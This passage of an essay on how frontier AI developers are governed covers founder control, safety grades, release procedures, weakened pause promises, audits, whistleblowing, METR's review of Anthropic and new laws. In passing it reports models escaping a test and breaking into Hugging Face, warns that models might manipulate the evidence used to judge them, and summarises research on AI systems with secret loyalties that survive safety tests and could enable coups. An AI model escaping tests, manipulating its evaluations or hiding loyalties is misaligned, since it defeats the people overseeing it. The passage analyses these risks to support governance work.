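Nobody can remove a controlling founder who turns out to be reckless or wrong, which is an objection to founder control and also weakens the argument that it makes responsibility clear. Knowing who made a decision is useful mainly if that person can then lose the job, and at SpaceX, Musk is the only person who can remove himself. The company warns in its prospectus that he does not work there full time, since he also runs Tesla and is involved in several other businesses.

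Fortune (2026) reported that investment officials wrote to SpaceX before its listing, objecting that its public stockholders would bear most of the financial risk without a real say. They wanted one vote per share. That would let stockholders remove founders, but Alphabet's stockholder meeting in June 2026 suggests it might do little for safety.

At Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official count, estimates that it would have received about 96% without the ten-vote shares, assuming the holders of those shares all followed the board's recommendation. Another proposal asked Alphabet to add oversight of AI to its audit committee's duties. It received 3.7% overall and, on the same assumption, 11.5% of other stockholders' votes. Some may have opposed it because Alphabet had recently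 created a Risk and Compliance Committee, although that committee met only once in 2025. Alphabet's outside investors clearly want more power, but there is much less sign that they would use it to supervise AI.

### Does structure predict conduct?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table gives the results for the companies described above.

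| Developer | Who controls it | Governance | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trustees elect most directors; founders have special votes | B | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, and through it two founders | C- | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | One founder | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, whose partners nominate most directors | D- | D- | F | D- |
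| xAI | SpaceX, and through it one founder | F | D | D- | F |

The other three developers did badly too. Z.ai received a D- overall, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The two companies with mission guardians came first and second out of nine. If structure made no difference and the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 36. But the result is partly circular as evidence for guardians, because company structure is one of the four components of the governance grade. Anthropic gets credit for having a Trust whether or not the Trust changes anything. The other three components concern whistleblowing, and Google scored 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7.

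Removing governance from the average leaves the top four in the same order, so circularity does not fully explain the ranking. But Google DeepMind, which has no guardian, matches Anthropic and OpenAI on risk assessment. It also did far better overall than xAI, although founders ultimately control both. A guardian cannot explain that gap, because xAI has none either.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Two of the four have mission guardians, so guardians made no visible difference to the commitment that would demand the most from a developer. They may, however, have prevented a larger retreat.

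Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from the effects of other differences, such as country, age, wealth and local law. The companies also chose their own structures. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they designed the Trust, and that concern could explain both the Trust and the better safety framework. Testing whether the Trust itself improved the framework would require similar companies that adopted guardians for reasons unrelated to safety, and there are none.

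The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive developer can look worse than it is. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The evidence given to the graders also described Anthropic's Trust as having five members, when it had only three at the time, so they were partly grading the Trust's intended design rather than its actual membership.

Comparing one company's grades before and after a change would be a better test, but timing has made this difficult. xAI gave up its benefit status before the first index appeared in late 2024, so it has no earlier grade. Anthropic got a C+ in the winter 2025 edition and again in summer 2026, after the trustees' appointees had become a majority of its board. But the graders' evidence ended less than two months after that change, too soon for the new majority to have had much effect.

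## Who can stop a model release from inside the company

Share structures determine who sits on a company's board, but the published rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow each company to release a model without a board vote. Managers normally decide under a safety framework, which is the company's policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it requires. Directors and trustees can step in only if they hear of a problem in time, and they rely on employees for most of their information.

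### From the first test to the launch

The table shows how a release proceeds under three frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used here took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The last column uses the 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
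| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the model? | Company specialists | Company specialists | Company specialists |
| Who writes up the risks? | The specialists, in a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, in a "safety case" |
| Who advises? | Other employees and, usually, trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety experts |
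| Who decides? | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Who is told? | The board and the Trust, after approval | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Governments, in some cases of serious risk |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | The Safety and Security Committee | Google's executives and Alphabet's board |

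At Anthropic, employees who did not write the Risk Report look for weak evidence and faulty reasoning in the draft. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They must promptly send the approved report and the employees' criticisms to the board and the trustees. Directors may therefore see the criticisms only after the decision has been made.

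One Anthropic employee has said that the trustees receive safety reports before each release. The current policy requires regular briefings for the trustees on testing and risks, but not a report before every release. Anthropic may release several models between Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

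The responsible scaling officer also approves individual development and release decisions, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. This gives one person a chance to object before a launch, though the chief executive can presumably replace them. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder has the standing to argue with Dario Amodei, but also has a fortune in company stock. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

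The trustees have a direct veto in one situation. Managers might argue that a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risk. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, so the trustees can refuse without having to persuade any director. But this veto comes from a company policy, not the charter, and the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy. The policy also does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role".

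In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) points out that the policy identifies the decision-makers, information Stokel-Walker could not find in the prospectus. Sharma still asks how Anthropic would resolve a dispute among managers, directors and trustees. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety, but the policy gives it no vote on releases. Only a majority of the full board can overrule the chief executive. Sharma also notes that the charter requires extra approval for one of the Trust's four seats, so the trustees may not be able to fill that seat alone.

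OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman or his delegate can reject them. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, so the group may be well informed but not independent. In 2025 the company put all its safety governance under the group, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The Foundation's committee, which is outside management, is a stronger check because it can halt a release that Altman has approved.

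Google DeepMind tests whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If it has, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. An internal body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, must accept the safety case before general release. This procedure depends less on one person than OpenAI's does, but the people who judge the safety case work for Google, and no trustee or foundation can overrule them.

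A company that cancels a release can still use the model internally, and a model can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's models did this when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, and Google DeepMind reviews some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the review a model goes through before internal deployment. If Anthropic finds that another internal model is much riskier than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

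A company must also be able to afford a delay. Sharma proposes that the finance chief work out, before a launch, what a 90-day pause would do to computing bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay. Directors who first learn the cost of a pause when they are asked to approve one will probably find it hard to agree. The estimate seems particularly useful at Anthropic, where a long delay could put funding from Google at risk. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, and he wants clear penalties for managers who bypass the rules.

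### How Anthropic loosened its own policy

Managers who find a safety framework too restrictive can try to change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment.

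The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
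- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, which is when a delay would probably hurt Anthropic the most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but its managers would make that choice.

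Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious because a pause by one company might move customers and talent to a worse one. But every developer can make the same argument. If three companies adopt Anthropic's rule and each suspects one of the others of cutting corners, none of them has to delay, even if all three would have preferred to stop together. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it when that required a large sacrifice.

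Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic changed its most important safety promise in February, shortly before the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board. At the time, the trustees had chosen at most three of the six directors, including Liddell, who had joined eleven days earlier. Those directors could not have been sure of blocking the change even if they had all opposed it.

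In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone might have taken a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop if it could not make a model safe. He expected the new policy to influence the company's choices somewhat, but he saw flexibility as its basic principle.

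In April, Anthropic responded to readers' questions by stating more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. This did not answer the main objection, because critics wanted an obligation to pause. A second April revision went further by letting the trustees order an outside review of a Risk Report and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trustees can now get a second opinion on technical evidence that none of them is trained to judge.

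In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes more about its reasoning and sets itself public goals. One goal was to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026. The goals are useful because employees can point to a deadline when they ask for money or staff. However, Anthropic sets the goals, may revise them and grades its own results. Mowshowitz was also sceptical of the Risk Reports, but after reading the August one he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the company had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

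OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the new rules OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the change, though some praised OpenAI for publishing its rules at all. OpenAI's procedure for amending the framework is also looser than Anthropic's, because the Safety Advisory Group recommends a change and the company's leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore both apply the rules and rewrite them, unless the Foundation's committee intervenes.

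### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three groups. The people who make and sell a product are the first line of defence and handle its risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance are the second line, and they set rules, advise the first group and check its work. Internal auditors are the third line. They examine whether the other two groups are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine.

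Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied this model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Suppose a company claims that its new model will refuse to help make a biological weapon. Researchers build and test the safeguards, and a risk team checks whether the tests were hard enough. An internal auditor then checks whether the tests took place as described, whether the safeguards are switched on everywhere, and whether the risk team ever objects. The auditor reports to the directors, who would otherwise hear only from the people in charge of the launch.

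In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate view of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors who don't understand the technology will miss what matters. The last problem is particularly serious in AI, because anyone able to spot a flawed safety test can probably earn far more by building models.

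An auditor might catch a failure like one at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so finding a dangerous exchange later meant going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors.

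An auditor with a complete list of the ways people reach the models could have found this gap by sending the same forbidden question through each of them, without a deep understanding of neural networks. The safety team had built the filters and had reason to think they were working. An auditor's job is to doubt that, but nobody checked for eleven months.

Anthropic has adopted parts of the model. Its responsible scaling officer does second-line work but also approves releases, and so is partly responsible for the decisions under review. The company promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic is also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems that requires periodic internal audits. These measures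 do not necessarily amount to a permanent team of auditors who can investigate any model and report their findings directly to the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Internal audit teams often concentrate on financial controls.

OpenAI has reorganised its second line. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and moved the work to other groups, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026). The tests may continue unchanged, and testers who work more closely with the engineers may learn about problems sooner. But if those testers now answer to managers with launch deadlines, the company no longer keeps them separate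 from the people who need to ship the product.

### What employees can tell the board

Employees usually know about a skipped test or a misleading report before any director does. Anthropic's policy lets them report suspected violations, anonymously or by name, to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The company must investigate promptly and protect the employee from retaliation. Directors receive a quarterly summary of the reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, and the company must tell them promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk.

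If a report concerns the responsible scaling officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who makes the release decision jointly with the officer. A report about him could therefore go to executives who work for him. An employee could still write directly to a director, but a guaranteed route to a director chosen by the trustees would be safer, especially while his sister, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board.

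California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these protections legally binding. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous reporting channel, and must update the person who made a report on the investigation. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but need not send a report to an officer or director it accuses. The law's special protection mainly covers people whose jobs involve those risks, so it may not cover someone in sales or finance who learns that managers misled the board.

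Contracts can keep people from speaking out even when the law would protect them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Any agreement it offers with such a clause must leave the person free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

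These promises make it easier to speak up but don't require anyone to listen. The State of AI reports that Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic in 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. A reporting channel is of limited use for a complaint like that because the complaint doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule. Directors are more likely to hear it if they regularly talk with researchers without managers present.

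### When AI does the staff's work

Employees can also stop a company by refusing to work, as OpenAI's staff showed when they threatened to leave in 2023. Suppose that training and releasing a model takes 200 specialists. If 120 of them refuse, the project probably stops. If AI systems later do most of the work and managers need only ten loyal specialists, the same 120 people can resign without delaying the launch.

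Anthropic's policy already addresses the possibility of models that could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Long before that point, each employee's refusal may have less effect. Staff could also know less about what the company is doing, because nobody has to explain a plan to a researcher whose help isn't needed. Fewer people would then know enough to use the reporting channels.

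A July 2026 policy revision reduced internal access to Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company used to promise unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. This is reasonable protection against leaks and spies, and 200 readers are still many people who could object. But the minimum is fixed, so it will cover a smaller share of the staff if the company keeps growing. The policy also does not require managers to choose readers from different teams.

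AI can partly replace the scrutiny that employees provide. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people as well as models. Its August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of part of the risk assessment. A model can read millions of records and has no financial stake in the company. But the managers under scrutiny control the model's training and instructions, and Anthropic warns that advanced models might manipulate the evidence used to judge them. The logs would be a better check on executives if directors or trustees could search them without asking an executive first.

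If staff lost their power, either the board or the chief executive could benefit, depending on who controlled the company's computers and models. A board that controlled them could use AI to keep the company running, so it would have less to fear from a mass resignation than OpenAI's directors did. But if the chief executive controlled them, he could keep running the company even after the directors formally dismissed him.

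Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine an extreme version of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, who might refuse. The researchers argue that advanced AI could remove that need in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that survive safety tests. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

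This remains a forecast about systems more capable than people across a wide range of work, and a group inside a company would still have to overcome governments and armies. But the argument about helpers also applies outside a coup. An executive who wants to hide a failed safety test needs colleagues to cooperate, and would need fewer of them if AI did the testing and wrote the report.

Davidson and his co-authors propose rules that forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several independent groups. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic similarly says that once AI can automate research, developers should restrict even the chief executive's ability to bypass the rules on using models. It lists this among the measures it cannot promise to follow alone, which is odd, because limiting its own chief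 executive's access would not obviously require a competitor's cooperation.

A company could require two people from different departments to approve any use of a model without its normal safeguards, and send the directors a record of each approval. It could also give trustees or a safety committee enough computing power, and a capable enough model, to check managers' claims themselves. Wider access creates more opportunities for theft and misuse, but overseers could avoid much of that risk by using the model on the company's secure computers instead of receiving a copy. The company would need to ensure that managers could not cut off this access during a dispute.

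## Auditors, regulators and courts as outside checks

Directors and trustees learn about risks mostly from the people whose decisions they oversee. Managers can mislead them without lying. If a test result has two plausible readings, staff who have spent a year on the model may sincerely choose the more favorable one, and a director who sees only the summary won't know there was another. The public has the same problem, because details about AI and its risks have come primarily from the companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

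An outside evaluator can give a board an account besides management's, and Anthropic's trustees already have the right to order an outside review of a Risk Report. The value of such a review depends on who does it and on what terms.

### What an evaluator needs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have expertise in testing advanced models, including how tests go wrong, and that they be independent of the company, which rules out owning its stock. Evaluators also need access to internal evidence, because the released product reveals little about models that only employees use. They need to be free to publish as well, or the company can suppress unwelcome results.

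METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is mostly financially independent of AI companies. Donors fund it, and it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free tokens (units of model use) from the companies. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing the goodwill of one developer would not bankrupt it.

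METR has also published criticism of Anthropic and been given access again. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and wrote that the section did not "adequately support" its conclusion. It faulted Anthropic, among other things, for relying on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

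Money does not guarantee access, however. METR can work inside a company only while the company lets it in, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, a large consultancy. Evaluators that sell other services to AI developers or their customers have more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

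From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

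The data covered models that Anthropic had never released, including the dates when most employees got access to them. Without those dates, an outsider would see a new model only at its launch and miss the months when it was already helping to build the next one. METR worked from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. In October, Anthropic began a broader arrangement under which six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

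METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion rests partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding but notes that much of the evidence comes from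 tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take the result seriously. It adds that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How the finding differed from Anthropic's August report

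Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors. METR read the unredacted version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

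The two organisations were closer on the number than the headlines suggest. METR's "twice as fast" compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, whatever the cause, while Anthropic was estimating only the speed-up due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times. Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a central estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the company put itself so near the twofold threshold or thought it might already have crossed it.

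That line matters because the remaining promises about delay in Anthropic's safety policy apply to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that by November Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

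METR published its review on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Nobody outside Anthropic can show that METR's review caused the change, and the company might have made it anyway. Still, within a week of the review, investors had a franker statement than the public got in August.

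### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR controlled its conclusions and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

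Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason, especially for anyone who worries about a race, but withholding the information means nobody else can check the work. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has argued that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access, and a second team could not repeat METR's assessment from the published version. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

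Anthropic also narrowed the review, which may be more troubling than the redactions. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may be an innocent explanation, but a company that can limit what a reviewer examines has less need to redact the findings. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

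Anthropic's reason for redacting doesn't apply to its own directors and trustees. They could read everything METR saw without helping a competitor, and they are best placed to act on it. For the public, Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators demand documents that METR could only request.

### What the law requires

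California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework that explains how their internal governance ensures staff follow it, and they must describe how they use outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

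The law makes a company's voluntary policy legally binding, because a developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about its risks. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause.

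New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers above the same revenue level. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Later violations can cost up to $3 million. For a company valued at $1.5 trillion, the publicity would do more harm than either fine.

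Illinois has gone further on auditing with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies it as the first state law with such a requirement. These developers will no longer be able to choose whether to be audited, but the value of the audits will depend on who qualifies as an auditor and what the developers must show them. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed procedures would not have produced METR's findings.

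The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed rules on who should do what inside a company. Developers of the most capable models agree to:

- give a board committee or another independent body the job of overseeing severe risks;
- make named executives responsible for managing those risks;
- have separate staff monitor and challenge that management;
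- arrange internal or external assurance that the whole system works.

Companies that sign the code also agree to use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign.

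The EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the voluntary code, though following the code is a recognised way to show compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model for its own evaluation and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Officials in California and New York have no comparable power to stop a release.

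### The White House accord

American federal policy relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (December 2026) reported that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

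The accord's commitments are voluntary, and companies are to hire auditors a month before anyone settles the minimum controls. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow review. The accord could still change something at Meta and SpaceX, where one founder controls the votes and there is no body charged with protecting the mission that could ask for a second opinion. An auditor there would at least create a record that investors, legislators or a court might later obtain.

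### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

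The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which avoids the restrictions that defeat most outsiders. They don't need to own stock, as they would to enforce a benefit corporation's duty, and they aren't trying to enforce a charitable trust, as Elon Musk was when he lost his case against OpenAI for suing too late. The law lets private plaintiffs seek an order to stop a practice if they have lost money or property because of it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet that test by diverting staff time to fight the practice.

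Winning will be much harder. A judge would have to decide that building advanced AI is unfair in itself, soon after the legislature chose to regulate it through SB 53 rather than ban it. The leaders' warnings are embarrassing evidence. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace" of improvement. But such warnings do not prove that stopping these five defendants would make anyone safer if developers elsewhere carried on.

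The suit might make information public even if it fails. If it survives the first motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. In Musk's unsuccessful case, testimony from the chair of OpenAI's safety committee revealed that the committee had twice asked for a delay.

### Private checks and public regulation

Critics of private structures argue, as does the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift, that society can't rely on companies to design their own restraints. Competition is the strongest support for this view. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because rivals might not stop, and no trust or foundation can bind a rival. A law can bind every developer within its reach, so a careful company doesn't have to fear that a careless one will overtake it. A company's founders and employees also can't abolish a law by their own vote, as Anthropic's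 apparently can with the Trust.

Anthropic's case for the Trust started from the observation that law had not caught up with AI, and events since then support it. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but audits don't begin until 2028, at least 17 months later. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic will in that time have made as much progress as would have taken nearly three years at its earlier rate. Meanwhile, private bodies have acted on matters no American law covered. OpenAI's committee obtained its delays, and Anthropic's trustees encouraged the company to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike a statute, which has to define its triggers in advance, a safety committee can also hold back a model because its members distrust a test.

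These arguments support having private checks, but they are weak reasons to do without public ones. The private interventions so far have been delays or restrictions that the companies could bear and, as far as anyone knows, did not resist. Nobody has seen a trust or foundation insist on a delay that would let a competitor take the lead, and a rule that applied to every developer would help most in that situation.

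The law could also help private guardians do their job better. Anthropic decided what METR could examine and what it could publish. A statute could guarantee auditors access and require them to send their full findings to the trustees or the safety committee. Managers could then no longer control that information, and the company's technical secrets would still be safe from its rivals.

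## Companies owned by foundations and trusts

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that nonprofit foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. A public authority supervises these foundations. The companies include the brewer Carlsberg, which a foundation has controlled since 1882, and Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Researchers therefore know far more about this kind of ownership than about anything an AI developer has tried. But they have mostly studied whether the companies do well, and much less whether the foundations stop them from doing harm.

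### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that holds a controlling stake in a business. A company's founder usually creates one late in life and gives it the shares, instead of selling them or leaving them to heirs. Under Danish law the founder can't take the shares back. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can demand its profits or sell it.

Many foundations keep control through shares with extra votes, as technology founders do. A foundation that owns a quarter of a company casts 77% of the votes if its shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one.

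The founder picks the first foundation board, and after that the directors usually choose their own successors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, however, appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, and some charters reserve a seat for the founder's descendants. Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no stock options. The fee averaged about $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample.

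The charter sets out the foundation's purpose. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, must first secure the continuation and development of its companies "on a sound business and economic basis", and it gives money to charity only if it has done so. This order of priorities is typical, and it makes an industrial foundation quite different from a mission guardian at an AI developer. The industrial foundation's main mission is the company's own success, so it seldom has to choose between its mission and profit.

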